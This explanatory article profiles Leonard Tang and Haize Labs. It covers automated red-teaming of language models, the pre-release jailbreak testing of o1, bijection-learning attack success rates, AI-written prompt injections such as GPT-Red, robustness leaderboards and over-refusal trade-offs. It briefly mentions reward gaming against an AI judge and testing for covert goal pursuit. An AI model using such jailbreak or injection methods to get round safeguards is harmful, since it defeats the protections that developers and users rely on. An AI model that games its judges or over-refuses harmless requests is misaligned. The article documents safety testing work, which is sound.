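# Leonard Tang on automated red-teaming and robustness testing of language models

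## Who Leonard Tang is and how Haize Labs tests AI systems

Leonard Tang is a co-founder of Haize Labs, a New York company that looks for failures in AI systems before their users run into them. He was its chief executive until September 2026, when the Canadian firm Beacon Software bought it. The company works mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on the applications that businesses build with them.

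Haize Labs became known in 2024 for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its owner can fix the fault. Red-teamers of language models spend much of their time looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Haize Labs automated this search with software that generates test inputs, scores the responses and chooses what to try next. Tang has since applied the same idea to more mundane and common failures, such as a bank's voice assistant misunderstanding a customer. Most of his public argument about testing concerns these failures.

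### Tang's path and the founding of the company

Tang studied mathematics and computer science at Harvard. In the first-person biography on eMerge Americas' *Leonard Tang*, a speaker page for a 2026 technology conference, he lists research on adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs chosen to make it fail), mathematical reasoning, computational neuroscience, interpretability and language models. He writes that much of this work went into Haize Labs' technology. He also had a place in Stanford's computer science PhD program, which he "dropped out of, before starting". He explained the choice in September 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2*. He said that several people on the team had worked on adversarial attacks as undergraduates and had planned to do PhDs. They saw companies releasing AI systems with long-term safety problems and basic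 reliability problems, and decided that somebody should work out how to test such systems rigorously.

Tang founded Haize Labs with Richard Liu and Steve Li. AI Engineer's *Leonard Tang*, a profile from a conference series for software developers, dates the founding to 2023, but Tang told The Cognitive Revolution that the company started "back in January", meaning January 2024, and came out of stealth that June. Tang's date is better supported, because the earliest post on the Haize Labs blog index is from 10 January 2024 and the technology reporter Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, also gives 2024. The company wasn't fully in stealth before June, since by February it had published a leaderboard of models with the AI platform Hugging Face.

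General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, led Haize Labs' seed round in the summer of 2024. The jobs site Simplify has a page, *Haize Labs*, that reposts press reports putting the round at $12.5 million, and one of those reports traces the figure to the company's recruiting materials. The page also includes a September 2024 report of a $100 million valuation. That figure is less well supported, since the trade outlet DevCuration found no primary source that verified any valuation.

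### Brittleness, and why a fixed test set misses it

Tang bases his case for a new kind of testing on what he saw in 2023 and 2024. He told theCUBE, a technology interview programme, that it had become very easy to build an AI product that looked impressive in a demonstration, but that many of these products "just never worked in production". His interviewer used the phrase "proof of concept purgatory" for large companies trying out AI products that they never put to use, and Tang agreed that he saw the whole market this way.

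He blames brittleness, the tendency of a model to behave very differently after a small change in its input, such as a change in wording, in the earlier conversation or, for voice systems, in background noise. Brittleness is different from randomness. A language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers can measure that variation by asking the question many times, and they can reduce it by having the model always pick the most likely word. Neither step helps with brittleness, because a model with the randomness switched off may still answer one phrasing correctly every time and a nearly identical phrasing wrongly every time.

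Developers commonly check an application against a "golden dataset", a fixed list of questions with approved answers. In *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Tang (2025) argued that such lists fail to capture the brittleness that keeps applications out of production. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a wrong answer to one in every thousand ways of asking about refunds. A test set of 200 refund questions, drawn at random from real traffic, has about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of containing none of the bad phrasings, so the developers will most likely see a perfect score. If the chatbot handles 100,000 refund questions a month, it will answer about 100 of them wrongly.

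Real golden datasets tend to be worse than a random sample. The developers often write the questions themselves, in tidier language than customers use, and then adjust the application until it passes. A longer list helps, but an expert has to approve every new answer. Even a long list can't fully cover conversations, because a customer's second question depends on the chatbot's first reply and nobody can fully script it in advance.

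### How haizing works

Tang's alternative is haizing, the company's word for automated stress-testing of an AI application before release. It draws on two older software engineering methods, fuzzing and property-based testing. Fuzzing feeds a program many varied inputs to find those that break it. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that must hold for every input (for example, sorting a list must not change its length), and testing software searches for an input that breaks the rule. This approach is attractive for AI because nobody has to write an approved answer to each question.

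Both methods need a way to recognise a failure, which is harder with a chatbot than with a conventional program that crashes or returns a value another program can check. A chatbot that misinforms a customer still produces fluent sentences and keeps running. Tang compares an AI application to a brilliant but naive intern, and told theCUBE that the gold standard would be a human overseeing it. People can't read every reply at the scale that fuzzing needs, so Haize Labs replaces the human expert with an AI judge, a language model that scores or classifies another model's output.

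Tang's favourite example of what can go wrong is Air Canada. He says the airline's chatbot offered a free discount to a traveller who "was just looking to ask some other question", and that the company suffered legal damage. The airline did lose the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024, but Tang misdescribes the conversation. The customer was looking for flights after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot described a bereavement fare that Air Canada did offer but got one condition wrong. It said the customer could claim the fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's own web page, which the reply linked to, ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The conversation took place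 in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. It is therefore doubtful that this was a generative AI failure, but businesses fear this kind of mistake from generative AI.

Suppose an airline used haizing to look for that mistake in a modern chatbot. Haizing begins with a written statement of what the application must and must not do, which Tang calls an AI code of conduct. His examples of rules include not mentioning competitors and complying with a financial regulator. The airline might write that the chatbot must never state a condition for a fare or refund that differs from the published policy. It would also need a rule that the chatbot must answer fare questions the policy covers, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every question would pass. Some customers can't write such rules but can recognize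 a bad reply. For them, Tang said, Haize Labs asks an expert to mark a small number of replies and infers the rules from the marks.

Haize Labs then turns the rules into judges. A judge for the fare rule would compare the conversation with the policy and give a high score to a reply that agrees with the policy, a low score to one that contradicts it, and a score in between to a vague one.

Next, software simulates the customers. One asks before booking whether a bereavement discount exists. Another has already flown and asks whether it is too late to claim it. A third mentions a funeral in passing while asking about luggage. The software can respond to the chatbot's replies, so each exchange can run for several turns.

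Haizing differs from simply running more tests because it uses the scores from the first batch to choose the second. Suppose the chatbot answers the first customer correctly but tells the second that a later claim "may be possible". That answer isn't quite false, but it gets a middling score. The next batch therefore concentrates on customers who have already flown, and varies the ticket date, their relationship to the person who died and how they push for a definite answer. After a few rounds, one of these conversations may produce a flat promise of a refund that the airline doesn't give, whereas undirected testing would mostly have covered luggage. AI Engineer mentions tree search, exploration of embedding space and gradient-based optimisation among the ways Haize Labs picks the next inputs. These methods are technically quite different, but all of them concentrate tests where failure looks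 most likely.

The search gives the developers a set of failed conversations. They fix the chatbot and run the search again, because a fix can introduce new faults.

A directed search selects unusual inputs, so the share that fail does not estimate how often real customers will encounter a failure. An airline that wants that number still needs a random sample of real conversations. Because the search steers towards low scores, it will also find the judge's mistakes as readily as real faults in the chatbot, such as when the chatbot was right but the judge misread the policy.

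Haizing also cannot test for a rule that nobody wrote down. Tang's version of the Air Canada story unintentionally illustrates this. A tester who believed it would write a rule against unprompted discounts, and could then miss a chatbot that misstates the terms of a real discount.

It is harder to say how much more haizing finds than a good fixed test set. In the 2025 talk, Tang described work for a major European bank and on the voice agents of a Fortune 500 bank. These are a vendor's accounts of its own customers. They are decent evidence that large companies want this kind of testing, but much weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

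### From jailbreaks to building agents

The company's business has changed a good deal in under three years. Six of the ten posts on the Haize Labs blog index for 2024 have red-teaming, jailbreaks or adversarial attacks in the title. In September 2024 Tang named the language model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs as customers. Two posts from late 2024 already point towards ordinary business use. One, with the database company MongoDB, is about securing systems that answer from a firm's own documents, and the other, with AI21, is about fitting AI21's model to the needs of businesses.

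By 2025 Tang was talking mostly about reliability. He opened his World's Fair talk with what he called the "last mile" between a demonstration and a dependable product. In August, The MongoDB Podcast's *The Secret to Trustworthy AI* (2025) presented fuzzing as a way to find edge cases in company applications. Tang's interview with theCUBE, in which he summed up Haize Labs' focus as "enterprise, enterprise, enterprise", is probably from the same year, though its page gives no date. In it, he places the Air Canada affair within "the last year" and lists four products (a judge, simulated testing, monitoring and a tool for improving the application) that match the home page of Haize Labs (2025) as it stood in May. Both details are consistent with the first half of 2025 but don't prove that date.

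This was mostly a change of emphasis, since Tang had already given short-term reliability as one of his reasons for starting the company. A 2026 recruiting page for Haize Labs calls the company "the AI that builds the AI" and advertises technology for deploying agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. By late August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Haize Labs*, the company was building agents for large businesses and testing them with its own "Reliability Harness", a package that includes simulated users, adversarial tests and filters that run while the agent works.

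Beacon announced its purchase of Haize Labs on 17 September 2026, for an undisclosed price. Beacon owns 45 software companies, which serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, including campgrounds and construction firms. Dina reports that the Haize Labs team, including Li, became Beacon's applied AI research group, with Tang as vice president of AI research. General Catalyst, an investor in Haize Labs, also led Beacon's $225 million funding round in June, which Dina (2026) covered in *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*. *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026), from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, lists Air Canada among the companies that Haize Labs had helped before the sale.

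### Independence as a tester

A company that tests an agent it built is not an independent tester. This matters little to a developer who wants to find faults before release. In-house testers may even do better at that, because they know the system and can get faults fixed quickly. Independence matters more to a customer, a regulator or a member of the public deciding whether to trust the agent, because the people vouching for it also profit from its sale. Haize Labs was never wholly independent, since the developers whose models it tested were also its clients, but it had no product of its own that depended on the results.

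When one team writes the rules, trains the judge and builds the agent, a rule it forgets will be missing from all three. If the team also uses the judge's scores to improve the agent, the agent may learn to score higher without getting better at the task, and a later test with the same judge will not reveal this. AI Engineer lists validation against human experts, on data the agent has not seen, among the company's services. This outside check would catch some of these errors, provided that the experts are not the same people whose preferences shaped the judge.

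Explaining the sale in his statement, Tang said that "the Fortune 500 will have no shortage of AI" and that the harder problem was making AI useful to the businesses where most people work. He came closest to addressing independence in an interview with theCUBE, where he said that the era of the third-party tester and annotator "is gone". He argued that a product's owner inside the business knows best what it should do, so power over evaluation should move to that person. This is a good argument about who should set the standard, but it doesn't settle who should check that a product meets it.

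In the same interview, Tang predicted a "SOC 2 for AI" within a few years and thought Haize Labs would do the testing. SOC 2 is a standard under which outside auditors report on how a company protects its customers' data, and its value to those customers depends on the auditor's independence. Haize Labs was closer to being an independent auditor in 2024 than it was after the sale. According to Simplify, Beacon has published no plan for the company's existing customers, so it is unclear whether Tang's group will keep testing other companies' systems.

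## Testing OpenAI's o1 before release: automated and manual red-teaming

In the summer of 2024, Haize Labs tested o1, OpenAI's first family of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released two of them, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. With them it published a system card, a document describing a model's safety tests, and listed Haize Labs in the acknowledgements as one of five outside red-teaming organisations (OpenAI, 2024).

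The next day, Tang and two colleagues, Aidan Ewart and Brian Huang, discussed the work with Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution. The published transcript seems to swap Ewart's and Huang's names in places, so it is often unclear which of them was speaking.

### What Haize Labs tested

A colleague of Tang's said that Haize Labs had the models for around a month, which fits OpenAI's account that outside testers had access from early August to mid-September. Some had much less time. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and a later one on 3 September, and finished its evaluation on 9 September. The colleague thought a month was enough for automated testing, because most of the work was connecting the software to OpenAI's interface, configuring it and checking that it ran smoothly.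 A manual red-teamer, by contrast, may spend hours on a single harmful request.

Haize Labs tried to get the models to comply with a large fixed set of harmful requests. These covered general misuse, such as illegal activity, sexual content, misinformation and fraud. The team left advanced biology and chemistry to specialists, which was sensible because only a chemist can tell whether a laboratory procedure would work, whereas a layperson can usually tell whether a model has helped with a fraud. The scientists who tested o1-preview for OpenAI found that it could write plausible chemistry procedures that left out explosion hazards, an omission that software checking only for refusals would not detect.

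OpenAI supplied new versions of the models during the test. Tang said the team could tell the model was changing but did not try to work out what OpenAI had altered. OpenAI's staff answered messages within minutes, and he thought they were careful about using feedback.

The team nevertheless had a narrow view of o1. One colleague had asked it so few ordinary questions that he was discovering its reasoning abilities "along with the rest of the world".

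Because of a confidentiality agreement, the team would not describe the attacks it used on o1, and Tang declined to say whether Haize Labs could read the model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI hid from users. He said that attacks spread over many turns of conversation worked well on all models, including o1, but nobody gave a success rate.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published one pair of figures for automated red-teaming by its partners. The partners' software took requests a model had refused and looked for versions it would answer. o1-preview resisted 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%. OpenAI did not credit these results to any one firm, so they are not a score for Haize Labs' methods.

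These results bear on Tang's claim that fixed tests miss failures, because OpenAI also ran o1-preview against fixed collections of known jailbreaks, and the model looked much stronger on those. It gave safe answers to 99% of jailbreaks taken from ChatGPT traffic and to 96% of those written by human red-teamers.

Repeated attempts alone could explain the gap between 96% and 44%. A model that resists each of 20 independent attempts with 96% probability will resist all 20 only 44% of the time (0.96^20). OpenAI did not report how many attempts the software made per request, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from clever searching and how much from repetition. The distinction may not matter much to a developer worried about misuse, since real attackers can also try again.

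OpenAI's results for human jailbreaks have a different weakness. Human testers wrote most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions of the models, and OpenAI then ran them against o1-preview, which generally did better. This is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed some old faults, but weak evidence about how o1-preview would fare against a person who adapted to it.

### Tang's case for automation

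Tang praised the work of Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker well known on Twitter, whom he described as a friend of the company. But he argued that one person could not find all of a model's failures because the space of possible inputs is too large. A colleague added that the number of possible five-paragraph passages is ten raised to an enormous exponent.

The number of possible prompts is not, by itself, a good argument for automation, however. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^900 sequences of 300 words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. A program that tests a billion of them covers essentially none of the possibilities, as does a person who tests ten, so automation helps only if there is some way to choose which prompts to test.

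Tang's better argument is that software can apply a good human idea at scale. When someone at Haize Labs or in the wider red-teaming community notices a weakness while experimenting with a model, the company builds a program that tries many variants of the idea on many harmful requests. It had even built what Tang called a "version of a Pliny bot". A person might try an idea on five requests and move on, but a program can try it on the whole set and repeat the test for each new version of the model. The team saw several versions of o1 in a month, so being able to repeat tests was probably at least as useful as speed.

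Tang and his colleagues acknowledged that much of the work still depended on people. People supplied the seed ideas, and one colleague described automated red-teaming as almost just "an augmentation of my ability to explore". A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming, similarly said that human experts need to create the first data and principles for automated tools to learn from.

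The AI judges made too many mistakes for the team to rely on them alone, so people checked the verdicts the judges were least certain about. This saves a lot of labour, but if a judge is sure that a harmful answer is harmless, no person reviews it. A tester can reduce this problem by also checking a random sample of the confident verdicts.

Tang still saw a "fairly robust opportunity" for amateurs to contribute, even with automated red-teaming. He said that many got quite far after thinking for five or ten minutes. A colleague expected a non-specialist to find o1 fairly difficult, but not impossible, to jailbreak.

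### The jailbreak on release

Pliny publicly jailbroke o1 within hours of getting access. Labenz asked how this could happen after so much red-teaming, some of it by software that imitated Pliny's approach.

Tang replied that "we actually have no idea" what OpenAI did with Haize Labs' results. OpenAI might have used them to train the model, or only as a final check. Tang said that even if his team had tested every variant of Pliny's prompts, it was unclear whether this would have made any difference.

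This is a reasonable answer about responsibility, but it leaves his case for automation untested. The weakness that Pliny used counts against automated search if the software missed it, but not if the software found it and OpenAI failed to remove it. Haize Labs could not tell Labenz which had happened.

His colleagues gave two further answers. One guessed that developers would rather find general defences than train a model to refuse a handful of known prompts, which generalises badly. The other said that a jailbreak is a matter of degree. If a developer makes misuse ten times harder, and the jailbroken model ten times less useful, it has reduced the risk even though somebody can still break the model. That seems right, but applying it requires measuring how much time or skill a jailbreak takes. Neither the interview nor OpenAI's card included such a measure for o1.

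Even if automated testing had found no failures, Pliny could still have found one. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from the kind of conversations a model will have, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million similar conversations. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about three million prompts without a failure. These figures assume that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half, the bound doubles.

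The calculation also doesn't account for an attacker, who chooses the inputs. A prompt that would come up once in a billion ordinary conversations hardly affects the average user, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and share it. Haize Labs' directed search resembles an attack more closely than random sampling does, so it is reassuring when the search finds nothing, but that result gives no numerical bound.

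### How automated and human red-teamers compare

Studies published since the interview mostly support Tang where the goal is fixed in advance. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of data from Crucible, a platform run by the security company Dreadnode where users try to break language models in set challenges, for example by extracting a secret. The data covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. When users automated at least part of their work on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

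The users chose their own methods, which makes the gap hard to interpret. People who can write attack software are probably more skilled and persistent than the typical user, and the median user made only 18 attempts in total. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who was using software from patterns in the data, and they acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. People working manually solved challenges faster, in a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 with automation. But this comparison is skewed too, because few people automate a challenge they can solve in a minute.

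Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. This seems at odds with the study's advice to combine human creativity with automation. It isn't strong evidence against that advice, though, since some users may have turned to automation only after getting stuck.

Such comparisons are difficult in general. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on attacks that adapt to a model's defences, points out that open competitions mix experts with beginners, so the average human result understates what a skilled person can do. Comparing the number of attempts is also misleading, because software can make orders of magnitude more than people can. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red-teaming has no standard definition of success.

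OpenAI later ran a cleaner comparison of human and AI attackers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material such as an email or a web page so that an AI agent will follow them. They took scenarios from a 2025 competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had AI models write new ones against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5, limited to one attack, roughly matched the human red-teamers. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still, substantially outperforming the humans.

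Giving people and software the same scenarios removes much of the selection problem in the Crucible data. But the effort was far from equal, because OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses in some of its largest training runs of this type. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

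GPT-Red weakens one of Tang's 2024 concessions. During training, it developed complex strategies, at least one of which was new to OpenAI's researchers at the time. So software no longer needs a person to supply each new idea, at least within a task that people have defined. But it still misses some kinds of attack. In early experiments, when OpenAI trained the attacker against a single target model, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many different models helped. A tester whose software has this problem could conclude that a model is robust when the attacks were just too similar.

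Harms that nobody put on the list are harder for automation to find, much as haizing cannot test for unwritten rules. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated attackers in general miss such harms, however efficiently they search. To illustrate this, Gaikwad gave 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests and 35 to the 375 translated ones.

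The result is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. An AI model labelled the answers, and no native speakers checked them. The 375 prompts are also the same 75 requests translated five times, so they provide less independent evidence than the total implies. Once someone had thought of adding languages, automation let the whole experiment run on a laptop in about two hours. This fits Tang's view that people supply the ideas and software scales them up. It also shows the weakness of Haize Labs' fixed set of requests for o1.

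Microsoft's red team reached a similar view from experience. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations. The team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built software to generate prompts, run attacks and score answers. People still decided which risks mattered and defined new kinds of harm. AI judges worked well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, where the team called in experts. The team also tested how chatbots respond to users in distress and developed guidelines for this with specialists in psychology and medicine.

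This account is based on the team's experience and does not measure how much people or software contributed. But the team had a strong incentive to automate as much as it could, so its continued reliance on people is more telling.

### What an outside tester can learn

Haize Labs could see o1's answers but not what OpenAI did afterwards. Other testers had different limits, which OpenAI (2024) disclosed in an updated system card on 5 December, when it released the full version of o1. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, could not read o1's chain of thought and had to prompt the model for short summaries of its reasoning. METR did not know the formats in which OpenAI had trained o1 to use software tools. It judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model had misused the tools. The results may therefore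 understate what o1 could do, partly because METR lacked information that OpenAI had.

An outsider may also test a different model from the one the public gets. OpenAI says the external red-teaming reported in December used a near-final version of o1, and judged that the results still applied because later changes were incremental. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card did not seem to describe the model OpenAI had released. He was right about the external red-teaming, but OpenAI says it ran its own safety evaluations on the release version. The later changes may well have been harmless, but if models are as brittle as Tang says, a tester should be wary of assuming that a little more training leaves their weaknesses unchanged.

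Labenz asked whether Haize Labs had any whistleblowing arrangement if it found that a future model could, for example, help to create a biological weapon. Tang answered that it was "too early to tell" what the right process would be, and suggested that required audits would give everyone a reason to disclose such findings early. So in 2024 Haize Labs had no clear route for warning the public. The o1 system card lists it as a participant in the testing, but OpenAI noted that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans to release the models.

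### Anthropic, AI21 Labs and OpenAI's own red-teamer

Tang told theCUBE that Haize Labs also red-teamed models from Anthropic and AI21 Labs before their release. He did not say which Anthropic models it tested or what it found. Haize Labs announced its work on AI21's Jamba model in December 2024 and called its automated red-teaming platform instrumental in that work. Both accounts come from the company, and neither includes a result that an outsider could check.

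OpenAI has since built much of this capacity itself. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. An in-house team can both find a weakness and fix it, which Haize Labs could not do with o1. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red in the competition scenarios, less than 4% of the attacks succeeded. This is impressive, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same system, so an outside tester with different methods would provide a better check.

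## Public robustness tests, and whether more capable models are harder to break

Haize Labs could say little about o1 because of its confidentiality agreement, but it had already compared models publicly. On 23 February 2024 its co-founder Steve Li introduced the Red Teaming Resistance Leaderboard in an article on Hugging Face. The leaderboard ranked language models by how well they resisted fixed, public sets of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers.

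### The Red Teaming Resistance Leaderboard

Haize Labs built the leaderboard because it found many automated attacks contrived and unlike anything real users write. Some attack software, for example, produces strings of odd text. A model that resists these strings may still comply when a person simply asks for something harmful or invents a cover story. One of Tang's colleagues later gave The Cognitive Revolution another reason to distrust such strings: developers can quite easily train a model against them.

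A fixed list of realistic prompts has the same problem. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 public prompts, and its developer trains it on those 50 until it passes the whole list. If it still fails 40 of 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, its users are barely safer, yet it now ranks above a rival that fails 20 on either list. This can happen without cheating, because training on known attacks is sensible and public prompts can slip into training data when companies collect text from the web. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of safeguards by the non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts, so they wrote new versions based on the ideas behind public jailbreaks.

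Other testers have moved away from fixed public lists. Scale Labs ranked models by how many violations they produced on 1,000 human-written prompts, but it has marked that ranking as deprecated as of January 2025. The security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. As of December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had tested the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. Keeping the items private makes the scores meaningful for longer, but outsiders can't check whether the prompts are fair, and Gray Swan has developed hardened models of its own.

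Haize Labs has probably not updated its leaderboard since the spring of 2024. The leaderboard's Hugging Face page, *red-teaming-resistance-benchmark*, was still running in February 2025, but its file history shows six changes, the last in about May 2024. The files are so small that the page probably just displays a table hosted elsewhere, so Haize Labs could have updated the results without changing these files. The files include no prompts or scoring code. A user, zhiminy (2024), asked in April whether there was a paper or report, and the page still showed no reply in February 2025.

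### Two jailbreaks from 2024

In 2024 Haize Labs also showed that a simple bypass could get Meta's Llama 3 to answer requests that Meta had trained it to refuse.

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) describes an automated attack that got five leading models of the time to give harmful answers to between 59% and 86% of requests. (This Li is Maximilian Li, not the company's co-founder.) The 320 requests came from *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used public test set. The attack was contrived by the leaderboard's standard, since no ordinary user would write such prompts. It is therefore relevant to deliberate misuse but hardly at all to the everyday reliability that Tang now emphasises.

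An AI classifier first labeled each answer as safe or unsafe. People then reviewed the answers labeled unsafe and removed the false positives, because the team had found that the classifier alone produced many. They kept an answer only if it was practical, relevant, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific. Many jailbreak papers of the time used a looser standard, and some counted any answer that opened with a phrase of agreement as a success. Nobody rechecked the answers labeled safe, so the human review could only lower the reported rates.

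The rates also depend on the number of attempts. Huang and colleagues tried each request 20 to 40 times, depending on the model, and counted it as broken if any attempt succeeded. This more than doubled the single-attempt rate on every model. The 86% is therefore the share of requests broken at least once, not the success rate of individual attempts.

### Did scale make the weakness worse?

Tang credited Huang with discovering that bigger and more capable models were more vulnerable to this attack. Here, he told The Cognitive Revolution, "scale actually makes things worse". The paper's main results give this only mixed support. They also include older attacks, which the team ran for comparison:

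| Share of HarmBench requests broken | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 82.1% | 78.1% | 86.3% | 64.1% | 59.1% |
| Any of 11 older attacks | 39.7% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 15.3% | 28.1% |
| AI-written attacks (PAIR) | 14.3% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| AI-written attacks (TAP) | 18.1% | 14.7% | 10.3% | 30.3% | 34.4% |

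Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable of the three Claude models, was the most vulnerable to the new attack. But Claude 3 Opus resisted it slightly better than the smaller Haiku, and GPT-4o resisted it slightly better than GPT-4o mini. Both of those gaps are small enough to be chance. On a second set of 50 requests, however, the attack succeeded on 88% with GPT-4o mini and 66% with GPT-4o, which is the opposite of what Tang's claim predicts.

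Huang and colleagues base the claim mainly on another comparison, in which they tried the attack at many levels of difficulty on 35 requests, with six attempts each. Within a model family, the attack's peak success rate was highest against the most capable model. With only 35 requests, each one moves the rate by almost three percentage points, so modest differences between models mean little. On the other hand, the team tuned the attack mostly on cheaper models to save money, which may have understated how vulnerable the expensive ones were.

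The same comparison more convincingly supports a narrower claim, that a successful jailbreak of a more capable model tends to yield a more useful answer. The attack makes models worse at answering questions in general, but the more capable models kept more of their ability while jailbroken. The danger can therefore grow even if the success rate stays the same.

Labenz put the opposing view to Tang's team, citing *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and others, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. Tang's colleagues largely accepted this. One described a FAR.AI study in which larger models needed less training on attacks than smaller ones to become equally robust to them. The other warned that a developer could credit its new defences for an improvement that came from a more capable model, and so overlook weaknesses in those defences.

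These views are compatible. In the table's Claude columns, all three older attacks worked less well as the models became more capable. A benchmark built from those attacks would have rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet the safest of the three models, yet the new attack worked best on it. A more capable model may be better at recognising familiar kinds of harmful requests, but it may also be able to follow instructions that a weaker model can't, and an attack can depend on that ability. Benchmarks average over attacks their designers already know, so they can understate the risk from an attacker who uses only the most effective one.

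The two OpenAI models show that this doesn't always hold. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the smaller model to all three rows of older attacks and slightly less vulnerable to the new one. *HarmBench* had already found that robustness did not depend on model size. Tang's result therefore suggests only that greater capability can create new weaknesses, and that a rising safety score can't rule them out.

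### Over-refusal as a cost of strict defences

A ranking that counts only harmful answers would put a model that refuses everything in first place. Tang repeatedly raised the problem of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In his example, a programmer asks how to "kill" a command in a computer terminal, and the model refuses because it takes the word literally. He also said that one promising defence, which interrupts a model when its internal activity looks harmful, made the model refuse fairly benign requests up to ten times as often as comparably safe models did.

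Even a small error rate matters here because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks every harmful request but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it blocks 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Tang said that Meta had trained Llama 2 so heavily to be safe that it refused too many requests, and had deliberately relaxed this for Llama 3. He expected developers to keep making models too strict or too permissive before settling on a balance, and thought that each application would need its own. This seems right, since a question about a dangerous virus means something different in a vaccine laboratory than in a children's homework app.

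Huang and colleagues measured the trade-off by using a second AI model to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs and outputs. Without screening, the attack succeeded on about 74% of requests in six attempts. Screening with Claude 3 Haiku cut this rate almost to zero but also blocked 96 of 100 harmless requests. GPT-4o mini cut the rate by 9 percentage points and blocked 12 of the harmless requests. A second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut it by 10 points and blocked none, at three times the running cost.

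The figure of 96 overstates the inconvenience to ordinary users, because the team sent the harmless requests in the same unusual form as the attack. A filter that rejected everything in that form would affect very few people. The result for the second copy of Sonnet is more worrying, because a screener as capable as the model it protected still missed most of the attacks. But all three screeners were general-purpose models following instructions, and a model trained specifically for screening might do better.

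Public rankings have begun to account for over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks. But developers can still train on the public evaluations.

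### Capability and investment since 2024

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since tested the link between capability and robustness on a wider range of models, using attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, describes 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, about 62,000 of which succeeded. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks and ran them on 19 models. Models with similar capabilities, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, differed substantially in robustness, and GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than the much smaller GPT-4o.

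The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the success of these attacks with each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. It gives an R² of 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, described the trend in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* as positive but slight, with more capable models doing "a bit better".

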